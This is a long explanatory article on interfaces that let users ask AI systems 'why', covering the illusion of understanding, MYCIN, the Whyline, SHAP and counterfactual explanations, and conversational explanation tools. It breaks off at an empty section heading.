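# Explanations on Request: Interfaces That Let People Ask an AI System Why, and the Illusion of Understanding It

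## What does it mean to understand a model, and why do people think they do?

Some AI systems let users ask why they received a score, label or recommendation. The user can click "why?", pick a question from a menu or type one, and the interface shows an explanation. An on-demand explanation is one that appears only when someone asks for it. Programmers built this feature into rule-based programs in the 1970s and 1980s, and researchers have since turned to explaining models that learn from data. Designers hope that people who ask will understand the system well enough to know when to rely on it. It is hard to find out whether they do, because people are poor judges of how much they understand.

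Suppose a private lender is looking through loan requests on a website that matches borrowers with lenders. One request shows a default risk of 70%, a model's estimate, based on past loans, of the chance that the borrower will miss a payment. The lender expected a lower figure and clicks "why?". The site lists two factors. A negative item on the credit report raised the estimate a lot, and the borrower's education lowered it a little. This sounds sensible, so the lender feels that the model now makes sense and moves on to the next request. The setting, though not the button, comes from *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), the first systematic test of whether AI explanations give people an illusion of understanding.

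The lender may have learned why the model gave this borrower 70%. That is local understanding, and a list like this one is a local explanation because it accounts for a single output. Global understanding means knowing how the model behaves across all borrowers, and it doesn't follow from local understanding. Chromik and colleagues point out that the features in such models interact, so the same value can change one prediction a lot and another very little. A bad credit report might count heavily against an applicant who borrows alone and hardly at all against one with a second earner in the household. A lender who concludes that "this model goes by credit reports" has generalised from one case and can't tell from the list whether that conclusion is right. The lender may also have learned almost nothing and only feel that they understand.

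Three terms help to separate these possibilities. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which the person uses to predict what it will do. The lender had one before clicking, which is why 70% seemed high. Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand the system, for instance on a scale from 1 to 7. Objective understanding is how well they do on a test of it, such as guessing the system's risk scores for ten new borrowers. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, recommends prediction tasks of this sort, together with interviews, for studying people's mental models.

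Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output, regardless of how the lender understands it. Suppose the 70% came mostly from the borrower's address, but the explainer (the procedure that computes the explanation) put the credit report at the top of the list. Even a lender who read the list carefully would end up with a wrong mental model. Overreliance means following the system's advice when it is wrong, as when the lender turns away a borrower who would have repaid. Faithfulness alone does not prevent this. An explanation can accurately describe how a model arrived at a bad prediction, and the lender may find the explanation so reasonable that they don't question the prediction.

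A lender can therefore rate their own understanding a 7 and fail the test. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a paper in the philosophy of science, argues that scientists as well as laypeople often feel they understand things they don't. The feeling still matters in practice, because people presumably stop asking questions once they have it.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known evidence for this gap, a series of experiments on how well people think they understand everyday devices such as zippers and can openers. They found that people tend to believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do, and they named this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth.

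*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the basic design. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, with each step causing the next, and rated themselves again. Next they answered a diagnostic question, which they could get right only if they knew the mechanism, and gave a third rating. For example, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), who later followed the same sequence in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, asked how pulling the handle of a manual air pump causes air to enter the chamber. Finally, participants read a short expert explanation and, in light of it, rated how well they had understood the device beforehand and how well they understood it now.

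Ratings fell once people had tried to explain. Most participants had apparently never noticed that they couldn't do it.

The fifth rating is closest to the lender's situation, since participants give it just after reading someone else's explanation. The standard experiment ends there, without having participants reproduce the expert's explanation from memory, so it leaves open whether that last rating is inflated too.

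Rozenblit and Keil ran the same kind of test on other sorts of knowledge to check whether people are overconfident about everything. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary of the results, the drop was absent for procedures, such as cooking a dish, and much smaller for facts, such as national capitals, and for stories, such as film plots. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the illusion mainly affects how people judge their understanding of causal systems with many parts. A model that turns loan applications into risk scores looks like such a system, and most of its parts are hidden.

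They proposed four causes, and each is easy to find on the lender's screen. One is that people overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. A bicycle seems clear while they are looking at it, but their mental image of it later turns out to have gaps. The lender's list seems just as clear while it is open. Chromik and colleagues expected users to make a further mistake here by reducing the list to a rule of thumb, influenced by what they already believed about AI, that does not fit the next borrowers.

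People who can name the top-level parts of a complex system often assume that they also understand the levels beneath. "Credit history," for example, names one input to the model that Chromik and colleagues used. That model combined the votes of 100 decision trees, each a branching series of tests on the borrower's data. Someone who knows that credit history went in, and which way it pushed one score, still knows very little about how the trees produced that score.

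People also have trouble knowing when an explanation is finished. Someone who names the capital of France knows the answer is complete, but an account of how a zipper works, or how a model weighs an application, has no such clear end point, so a person may not notice that half of it is missing. Most people also get little practice explaining a whole mechanism to a listener who might spot the gaps, whereas they recall facts and retrace procedures every day.

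### How well the illusion holds up

Rozenblit and Keil had found the illusion for natural phenomena such as tides as well as for devices. Later researchers found it in children and in both expert and novice adults, and for social topics such as voting and mental disorders. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) had people explain in detail how public policies work. Participants then felt they understood the policies less well, and their political attitudes became more moderate. Neither happened when people instead listed their reasons for favouring a policy. Crawford and Ruscio reported in 2021 that three preregistered attempts had failed to reproduce the change in attitudes. The contrast between giving reasons and giving a mechanism still matters for AI explanations, because an interface that lists the features behind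 a score gives something closer to reasons.

Some of the original effect may come from a badly worded question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* observes that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to pair a phone with it, not learn about short-range radio waves. If people first rate how well they can use a zipper, and later how well they can explain its insides, their ratings will drop even if they were never under an illusion. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this on 83 students with a zipper and an air pump, telling half of them from the start to rate their grasp of the physical mechanism. That shrank the illusion by a moderate amount (0.6 standard deviations) and eliminated it for the air pump. The experimenters also had some students compare each device with similar ones before explaining it, hoping for deeper explanations. The illusion grew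 instead, so thinking more about a device evidently doesn't show people whether they can explain it.

The wording problem also applies to questions about AI. A lender asked "How well do you understand the risk score?" may rate their ability to use the score rather than their knowledge of how it works.

A more damaging objection is that the drop may have little to do with the thing explained. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments that tested this. In the first, 240 people rated how well they understood six devices, including a helicopter and a zipper, then explained one and rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the device they had explained and also for the five they hadn't. The second experiment, with 327 people, added a control group who explained nothing and instead copied out a description of a room.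 Their ratings also fell, about half as much as those of the people who explained something. The third, with 264 people, found the same pattern with a mix of devices, natural phenomena and economic policy.

So part of the classic drop in ratings comes from asking people the same question twice. They may take the repetition as a hint that their first answer was too high, or use the extra time to think again. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* discusses another possible cause, the statistical effect called regression to the mean. People whose first rating was extreme by chance will tend to give a more moderate second one. But this should raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it is hard to see how it could lower a whole group's average.

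The drop in people's ratings of their own understanding that remains after subtracting the control group fits two accounts. On what Meyers and colleagues call the "general overconfidence" model, people overestimate their knowledge of everything, and failing to explain any one thing lowers their confidence in all of it. On their "linked illusions" model, people have a separate illusion about each thing, and one failure makes them doubt the others. Procedures such as recipes can help decide between the two, because general overconfidence should extend to them. In a doctoral thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion*, Meyers (2024) found no illusion for common procedures, as in 2002, but did find one for familiar film plots. When the mixed design included procedures, the drop disappeared for all items, which is hard to explain under either model and suggests that the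 measure is somewhat fragile.

Meyers also had ChatGPT grade the explanations that participants wrote, which produced what may be the thesis's most useful result for interface designers. For the items people had explained, their ratings fell more when there was a wider gap between how well they thought they understood the item and how well they had explained it. There was no such link for the other items. Meyers concludes that failing to explain something shows people particular gaps in their understanding of it and also makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things for a while. Wilson found that ratings dropped even more for devices people had not explained than for those they had, and part of the drop remained a week later.

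It seems safe to believe that people overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, but it is much less settled how specific this illusion is to mechanisms. A drop in people's ratings of their own understanding is weaker evidence than it first appears, because people can become more modest without becoming more accurate. If people feel less sure that they understand an AI system after a quiz, the experimenter needs a comparison group who rated their understanding twice without taking the quiz.

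### Why a "why?" button could go either way

In Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, people lost confidence when they had to produce an explanation, whereas a "why?" button gives them one. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that people who watch somebody explain a topic seem especially prone to overestimate how much they have understood.

People may feel they understand something better without hearing an explanation of it. Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, told people about novel natural phenomena without explaining how they worked. People rated their own understanding higher when told that scientists understood the phenomenon than when told that scientists did not, but only if the scientists' explanation was supposedly available to them rather than kept secret. If the finding extends to software, a lender could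 feel better informed merely because there is a button for requesting explanations. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get, though it argues for this rather than measuring it.

The same button can also test the lender's understanding. The lender might guess what the list will contain before opening it, and guess wrong. Or the lender might ask about two borrowers with equally bad credit reports and find that the report doubled one estimate and hardly changed the other. The lender then sees that their rule about credit reports fails, and that they don't know how the model combines credit history with everything else. This is much closer to what happened to the people who had to explain a zipper. But a lender who already feels that the model makes sense has little reason to ask about the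 second borrower.

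## How did the first interactive systems answer "why"?

The first programs that could answer "why?" kept a record of their own steps and looked the answer up in it. One early example, SHRDLU, was a program from the early 1970s that moved blocks in a simulated world. In the annotated dialogue *Winograd's SHRDLU*, a user asks why the program picked up a green pyramid, and it answers "to get rid of it". The user asks why it did that, and it answers that it was clearing off the red cube. Each answer is the next goal up in the program's goal tree. Two later systems, the medical adviser MYCIN and a debugger called the Whyline, turned this idea into full interfaces for asking questions.

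### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on which bacteria might be causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules from experts. According to one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (as shown by a laboratory stain) and round, there is strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. The weight measures how firmly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

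MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It tried each rule that could conclude something about the organism's identity. If a rule depended on a missing fact, finding that fact became a new goal, and MYCIN either tried further rules or asked the physician. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe the "history tree" in which the program recorded every goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed.

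The WHY command started as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of this work, reports that Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, MYCIN's programming language. The group realised that an English version would partly explain to a physician why MYCIN was asking a question. They could produce the English version automatically because all the rules used the same 60 or so building blocks, each of which could have its own template. Randall Davis then renamed the command WHY and added the history tree and a second command, HOW.

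In an example from Scott and colleagues, MYCIN is trying to identify an organism, and its fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN first prints its interpretation of the command, since "why" alone could mean several things, and then the goal, which is to find the organism's category. It then prints Rule 037, which connects the question to the goal. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

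If the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one level and explains that it needs the category to determine the organism's identity. It also prints Rule 003, which links the two. The physician can keep typing WHY until the chain reaches the goal at the top of the tree, recommending a treatment.

HOW goes down the tree instead. Every line on the screen has a number, so the physician can type HOW 1.3 to see how MYCIN determined that the organism was facultative. That conclusion came from Rule 027, which gave a weight of 0.8 to facultative and 0.2 to anaerobic. When the physician asks the same about the gram stain, MYCIN displays "You said so" and cites question 11. The branch ends there, and a physician who answered question 11 incorrectly can see where the mistake entered.

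After a consultation, physicians could also type questions in English, including questions about conclusions that MYCIN had not reached. If a physician asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program looked up every rule that could have led to that conclusion. It found one, Rule 033, and reported that the rule required a round organism and this one was a rod. MYCIN could also answer some questions that rested on a mistake. If a physician asked why it hadn't identified the organism as *E. coli* when it had, the program explained how it had reached that identification.

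The typed questions were less reliable than the two commands. MYCIN recognised them by matching words against about 50 patterns and had no memory of the conversation, so the physician had to name "ORGANISM-1" every time. When the researchers later reviewed its poor answers, they found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the physician knew and what had come before.

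*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* cites a survey in which 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a clinical advice program. The survey shows that physicians wanted explanations, but not that explanations would help them understand a program better.

### What the rules left out

MYCIN's answers described the program faithfully, since the rule on the screen was the rule the program was using, but they were much weaker as explanations of medicine. William Clancey, who had helped build the explanation features, discovered this when he used MYCIN's rules in a tutoring program for medical students called GUIDON. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), he reports his surprise at how little the explanations could help a student.

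MYCIN always answered WHY with the rule that needed the missing fact and the goal that the rule served. But a physician might have meant "why should I believe this rule?" or "why are you asking this now?" Davis pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer either question.

MYCIN has a rule against giving tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN's rules don't include this reason, so a physician could type WHY repeatedly without learning it. Clancey explains that the reason matters in practice because someone who knows it can also see when to break the rule. If the infection might kill the child, it is worth giving the drug even though it discolours the teeth.

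The order of MYCIN's questions had the same problem. The program established that a patient had meningitis before it asked whether the meningitis was bacterial. This sensible strategy of going from the general to the specific existed only in the order in which an expert had written a rule's conditions. Other sequences had no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so it considered alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543). A physician might reasonably think that alcoholism was the bigger risk, and WHY gave them no way to find out that the order was accidental.

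Rules with very different purposes also looked alike on the screen. In one consultation that Clancey reproduces, asking WHY brings up a rule that if a patient is not immunosuppressed, it is "definite" that they have not received corticosteroids. Steroids weaken the immune system, so the rule reasons from the effect back to the cause, which spares the physician another question. But it has the same if-then form as a rule about what causes meningitis, so a student could easily mistake it for a statement about physiology.

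Clancey found that when physicians had to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't, or did so slowly and tentatively. Rozenblit and Keil found something similar with zippers, but Clancey's physicians were experts and their rules mostly worked. The reasons people give can also be useful even when they're wrong. Medical students used to learn that "bacteria eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but it can still satisfy people, and it still works as a memory aid that can help them reach the right diagnosis.

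To fix this, Clancey stored the missing knowledge separately. He and a colleague reorganised the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, with an explicit hierarchy of diseases and general strategies such as considering common causes before unusual ones. They spent many hours with the original authors working out what each rule was for. Clancey also wrote a program that tied 40 of the meningitis rules to the usual course of an infection. It could explain, for example, that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs. A trace of MYCIN's reasoning could not have supplied this fact, because MYCIN never used it to reach a conclusion.

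### The Whyline

"Why" is easier for a debugger to answer, because programmers who ask it usually want to know about the program itself. An accurate account of the program's steps is much closer to what they need.

Programmers' usual tools don't let them ask directly why a program produced a wrong result. They have to guess which code caused it, then either set a breakpoint, which pauses the program at a chosen line, or have the program print out values. If the guess is wrong, they end up inspecting irrelevant code. *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* (Ko and Myers, 2010) cites a study in which developers' first guesses were wrong almost 90% of the time. The Whyline lets programmers start from the output, which they can see.

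*Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) describes the first version of the Whyline, built for Alice, a programming environment in which people make interactive 3D worlds by dragging tiles of code into place. One participant, called Ellen in the paper, was making a Pac-Man game. Pac was supposed to shrink when the ghost caught him, but he didn't. Ellen pressed a "why" button, then chose "why didn't", Pac, and the question "Why didn't Pac resize .5?" The Whyline drew a small chart of the events that had kept him from shrinking. A condition in the code was false because Pac had already eaten the big dot, after which the ghost no longer chases him. Ellen had misunderstood what had just happened, and without the chart she might have gone looking for a bug that didn't exist.

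The tool built its menu of questions from the program. For "why did" questions, it listed the visible changes that occurred while the program ran, such as an object moving or changing colour. For "why didn't" questions, it analysed the code for changes that could have occurred. This limit kept the menu manageable, since an infinite number of things fail to happen in any program. It also fit the earlier studies, in which programmers had asked only about things the code might plausibly have done. When the user pointed at a question, the tool highlighted the code behind it.

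The Whyline answers a "why did" question by tracing the event back through its causes, which are the values that went into the event and the conditions that allowed its code to run. If a line on the screen is black, for instance, the tool can follow the colour back to the instruction that created it.

A "why didn't" question has no event to start from. The tool first checks whether the event did happen, since people often misread what they see. If it didn't, the tool looks for what kept the code from running. Perhaps a condition was false, as with Pac, or perhaps nothing in the program calls that code. In the second case, the tool repeats the search for whatever should have called it, and keeps working backward. For a wrong value, such as a text box that is grey instead of red, the tool compares the path that would have produced red with the path the program took and finds where they diverge.

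The later version for Java, a language that professionals use, had to handle far larger programs. It records a run of the program and then replays the output like a film. The user finds where something went wrong, clicks on it and picks a question. The full set of causes can be enormous. Ko (2018) notes in *Big ideas behind the Whyline*, a talk on the project, that participants worked with answers spanning more than 50,000 lines of code but looked at only a few dozen. They could do this because the tool revealed one cause at a time and let them choose which to follow, much as a physician could keep typing WHY.

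### Did the Whyline help?

In the 2004 evaluation, participants had 90 minutes to build a Pac-Man game with six required behaviours. Four people worked without the Whyline in a first study, and five worked with it in a second. Ko and Myers identified six closely matching bugs that came up in both studies. For these bugs, the Whyline cut the time from noticing the failure to finding its cause by an average factor of 7.8. For example, one participant without the Whyline took 330 seconds to work out why Pac wouldn't shrink, while another who had it took 38 seconds. People with the Whyline also completed 40% more of the required behaviours (3.20 against 2.25 on average).

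Most of their questions were about why something had not happened. "Why didn't" questions made up 68% of those asked without the Whyline (17 of 25) and 79% of those asked with it (19 of 24). The first person to try the Whyline had a version that couldn't answer such questions, and immediately decided that "this thing is useless". Ko and Myers then added support for them, along with other changes between sessions. Participants found the Whyline useful for 19 of their 24 questions overall, with the count rising from none of the first person's three questions to all five of the last person's.

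The eightfold gain is hard to trust because there were only nine people, they were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and the tool kept changing. The six bugs were also ones that happened to occur in both studies. The Whyline probably helped a lot, but the factor could easily be very different in another sample.

The first Java study compared nine Whyline users with 18 self-described experts from an earlier study, all looking for the same fault in a painting program. The Whyline users took a median of 4 minutes and the experts 10, though most Whyline users called themselves novices. Novices tended to do better with the tool than skilled developers. The novices asked why the line was black, whereas the skilled developers first guessed at a cause and then searched the menu for a question about it.

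Ko and Myers (2009) then ran a better-controlled experiment, reported in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*. They gave 20 students on a software engineering master's course two real bugs from a 150,000-line program. Ten used the Whyline, and ten used a breakpoint debugger with an otherwise identical interface. All ten Whyline users solved the first task, compared with three in the other group, and they were twice as fast. Four Whyline users solved the harder second task and nobody in the other group did, but the groups did not differ in speed.

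This time people rarely asked "why didn't" questions, with a median of zero on both tasks. Those answers could take up to a minute, which frustrated the people who tried them, but Ko and Myers can't say whether the delay put people off or the tasks didn't call for such questions. So the 68% from Alice may not apply to other kinds of work.

The experiment also showed a limit similar to the one Clancey had found in MYCIN. The Whyline led people to the faulty code but often didn't help them understand what was wrong with it, because the tool has no information about what a program is supposed to do. The sample was still small, no participant had worked on the program before, and neither group could edit the code, which developers normally do while debugging.

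### What made the answers dependable

Both systems could answer from a record of what had happened, so they didn't have to estimate it afterwards. An interface to a learned model usually can't do this in terms that a person would understand. The Whyline depended on a complete record, though, and could handle only a few minutes of a Java program's run. If the call that should have made something happen was in code that had never loaded, the tool left that call out of its "why didn't" answer.

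The designers also limited what people could ask. The Java Whyline leaves out questions such as "why didn't x = 6.08?" because there could be too many reasons for the answer to be useful. Users sometimes have to settle for a question close to the one they had in mind. In return, when Ellen picks "Why didn't Pac resize .5?", her question specifies exactly what she expected to see, whereas MYCIN had to assume a meaning for a physician's "why".

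Debugging also lets people test their understanding almost at once. When Ellen thought she knew why Pac hadn't shrunk, she said she would try again without eating the big dot. If she was wrong, she would see that within seconds. Ko and Myers noticed that Whyline users in the Java experiment decided sooner that they had found the faulty code and were generally right, so their confidence seems to have been justified. A physician who misunderstood one of MYCIN's rules could feel just as confident and might not discover the mistake until the patient got worse.

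## How does an interface answer "why" about a learned model?

MYCIN could answer "why" by printing a rule, but a learned model has no such rule. A lender could trace this application through all 100 of the loan model's decision trees without learning why the applicant got 70%, so the interface has to compute a simpler answer.

An interface answers "why" in five steps. It works out what kind of question the user is asking, chooses an explainer that can answer it, runs the explainer on the model, displays the result and offers a follow-up. Designers make choices at every step, and different choices can produce different answers about the same applicant.

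### Sorting the questions

Several later interfaces start from a list of questions that Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, called the XAI question bank (XAI is short for explainable AI). They began with the technology. They surveyed the existing explainers, worked out which questions each could answer, and then discussed the list with 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM. Of the bank's nine categories, three cover general facts about the system: its training data, its output and its accuracy. The other six are about how it makes predictions:

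| Type of question | The lender's version | An explainer that fits |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model estimate risk in general? | A ranking of features, or a plot of one feature's average effect |
| Why | Why did this applicant get 70%? | Feature attribution |
| Why not | Why didn't this applicant get a low-risk rating? | Counterfactual explanation |
| What if | What would the estimate be with a smaller loan? | What-if editing |
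| How to get another result | What would have to change for a low-risk rating? | Counterfactual explanation |
| How to keep this one | What could change without affecting the rating? | A rule stating which features are enough to guarantee the rating |

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, expanded this matching into a guide for product teams. They tried it on a system that predicts which patients are at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. Nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions. One participant asked whether adjusting a patient's care would help, which the team filed under "how to get another result". An explainer can only partly answer that. It can find a change to the patient's record that would lower the predicted risk, but this may not be a treatment that would lower the actual risk.

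The question bank also has gaps. Of the 170 user questions that the IBM practitioners recalled, 46 fitted none of its categories. Some were about a particular product, but others were general, such as how the system changes over time or why it uses a certain feature. The last question raises MYCIN's tetracycline problem again. A model may have learned that bad credit reports go with missed payments, but it doesn't contain a reason for this, so no explainer can extract one.

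Liao and her co-authors acknowledge that they collected users' questions from practitioners rather than from users. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few papers that had used the question bank to study what users need. An interface that answers every question in the bank therefore covers what explainers could do around 2020, which may not be what a lender wants to know.

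### Dividing up the credit

Feature attribution gives each input feature a share of the credit for an output. The list that the lender saw came from SHAP, a widely used method. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's estimate for this applicant and a base value.

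The base value is what the model would predict, on average, without any information about the applicant. In the data that Chromik and colleagues used, it was 32%, the share of past loan requests that ended in default. The applicant's prediction of 70% is 38 points higher, and SHAP divides that difference among the features.

For simplicity, suppose that only the credit report and education matter. The explainer reveals them one at a time and measures how the average prediction changes. If it reveals the bad credit report first, the prediction might rise from 32% to 72%, then fall to 70% when it reveals education. That gives the credit report 40 points and education −2. In the other order, education might lower the prediction from 32% to 26%, and the credit report would then raise it to 70%, which gives education −6 points and the credit report 44. Neither order is more correct, so SHAP averages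 each factor's points across the two orders. The credit report gets 42 points and education gets −4, which add to the initial 32% to give the final prediction of 70%.

For n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. v(S) is the average prediction given only the features in S, so the last bracket is the change from adding i. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. Chromik's seven features have 5,040 possible orderings, and the number grows so quickly that explainers for larger models usually estimate the sum from a sample.

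Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of shares, only Shapley values have three properties. The shares add up to the prediction, and a missing feature gets nothing. If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, regardless of which other features are present, its share doesn't shrink. This is a good argument that the division is fair, but someone who reads the shares won't necessarily know how the model behaves.

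The calculation also depends on what it means to hide a feature. Most models can't run with education left blank, so the explainer has to fill something in. It can use the education of borrowers picked at random, but this may create unrealistic combinations, such as a tiny income and an enormous loan. Or it can pick only borrowers who match the applicant on the features already revealed. This avoids unrealistic combinations, but it can give credit to a feature the model never uses, because that feature is correlated with one it does use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two approaches agree in general only if the features are independent, which is rare in loan data.

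Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, where the median correlation between two methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5. So two websites could run the same model on the same applicant and give quite different reasons.

Even a single method can give different reasons after developers retrain a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining with a new random seed changed the top SHAP feature in 68% of 77 public datasets. This happens when features carry much of the same information. If income and loan size overlap in this way, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and the next may produce one that relies mostly on loan size. SHAP's explanations of both models can be correct. But a rejected applicant who hears that income was the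 main reason will probably take this as a fact about their application, when it may be partly an accident of training.

### Changing the input

A list of shares often doesn't answer the user's next question. One of the IBM practitioners worked on an inventory tool that used LIME, an earlier attribution method. The tool could indicate that a pair of trousers wouldn't sell because they were boot cut, but the practitioner wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have been any different.

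A counterfactual explanation answers this by stating a change to the input that would have changed the output. The explainer alters the applicant's data until the result changes, usually looking for the smallest change that works. If the site counts anything under 50% as low risk, the answer might be that a clean credit report would have been enough for a low-risk rating.

It isn't obvious what the smallest change is, though. Someone has to decide whether clearing a credit report is a bigger change than halving the loan. Some tools return several counterfactuals instead of choosing one. Even then, none of them may be useful to the user, for instance if they all involve having fewer children.

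With what-if editing, the user makes the change. The lender enters a clean credit report or a smaller loan, and the interface runs the model again. Unlike an attribution, the new number is the model's own prediction for the edited applicant, so the explainer can't get it wrong. There is also a theoretical argument for this approach. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and similar methods can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, even close to the case they explain. The proof doesn't show that this usually happens. They also found that once someone has a definite question about a model, running the model many times can work better than many more complex methods.

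However, users have to think of the right edits themselves. The model in Chromik's study takes five features with two possible values, one with three and one with four, so it can distinguish only 384 kinds of applicant. A computer could list the predictions for all of them almost instantly, but a lender making edits by hand might try ten.

To answer the general "how" question, an interface can show a feature's average effect in a partial dependence plot. For example, the explainer gives everyone in the data a bad credit report and averages the model's predictions. It then repeats this with a clean report and plots the two averages side by side.

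### Right about one applicant, misleading about the next

Attributions can mislead people even when the model is simple and the explainer makes no mistakes. Suppose a model looks only at the credit report and at whether the household has a second earner, and gives these estimates:

| | Borrows alone | Has a second earner |
|---|---|---|
| Bad credit report | 68% | 20% |
| Clean credit report | 20% | 20% |

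Suppose also that a quarter of past borrowers fall into each box, so the average is 32%. The two features interact, because a bad credit report matters only for someone who borrows alone.

The first applicant has a bad credit report and borrows alone. Whichever feature the explainer reveals first, the average prediction rises from 32% to 44%, and revealing the other raises it to 68%. Each feature adds 12 points in one order and 24 in the other, so each is credited with the average, 18. The list shows +18 for each feature, and 32 + 18 + 18 = 68.

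The next applicant also has a bad credit report but has a second earner. A lender who has learned from the first list might start with 32%, add 18 points for the credit report, and expect 50%. The model instead outputs 20%, the lowest value it ever gives.

The second applicant's list shows +6 for the credit report and −18 for the second earner, even though a clean credit report would make no difference to this person's estimate. For the first applicant, a clean report would lower the estimate by 48 points, not 18. The average-effect plot shows 44% for a bad report and 20% for a clean one, but that 24-point gap isn't the effect for any applicant.

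The lists correctly divide up a difference from the average among the features. The lender reads them as showing what would happen if a feature changed. The two match in a model that only adds up separate effects, as long as the comparison is with an average borrower, but they can differ when features interact.

*Shapley Sets* (2023) makes the same point with the formula x₁ + 2x₂x₃. If the three features are independent and average zero, and all equal 1 in the case being explained, they get equal shares. Yet changing x₂ or x₃ has twice the effect of changing x₁. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a worse case, in which every feature gets the same share of the output whatever its value.

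It is hard to say how common these interactions are. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) describes a benchmark in which about 71% of explanations contained them. The true figure is probably lower, because the detection method also found interactions in models that couldn't have any.

An explainer can show interactions separately. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) extends SHAP to do this for pairs of features. The first applicant's list would then show 12 points each for the credit report, borrowing alone and the combination, so the lender can at least see that the two work together. But seven features make 21 pairs, or 127 groups if the explainer includes every possible combination.

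In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) suggest grouping only the features that interact significantly. In this example, that would give a single 36-point entry for having a bad credit report and borrowing alone. They found their explanations more accurate than SHAP's and easier to interpret than a list of every combination. The lender would still have to change one of the two features to find out that this removes the whole effect.

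### Tabs, buttons and free text

An interface also has to let people reach these explainers. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, built four interfaces for the same loan task, using the same public dataset as Chromik and colleagues. All four offered SHAP, a counterfactual explainer, what-if editing, average-effect plots and the path through a decision tree.

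The first was a dashboard with a tab for each explainer. Users can see everything available, and the software never has to interpret a question. But users have to do the first two steps themselves, working out what kind of question they have and which tab answers it. In another dashboard, users looking for the most important features for one person had to open the right tab and then switch to explanations of single cases, select the person and rank the features.

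The second version was a scripted conversation. The assistant first asked whether the user wanted to know about the current prediction, an edited applicant or one feature's general effect. The user then clicked on one of five fixed questions and, if necessary, chose a feature from a menu or filled in new values. After each answer, the conversation returned to the start. Like the Whyline's menu, the fixed list prevents misunderstandings by limiting what people can ask, so a lender with a different question has to choose one of the five. The third version used much the same script but also prompted users to check the three features that had mattered most in their own initial decision.

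In the fourth version, users could type whatever they liked. GPT-4 read the question, called one of the explainers and wrote a reply based on the result. This took an average of 13 calls to the language model per loan application. The interface also suggested the five standard questions, in random order, for people who didn't know what to ask. GPT-4 was describing a separate loan model, which is a different task from explaining its own output.

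Free text requires the least work from the user because the software chooses the explainer. It also makes mistakes harder to spot. A lender can see which tab is open but may have no idea which explainer produced a fluent paragraph.

### Turning a question into a command

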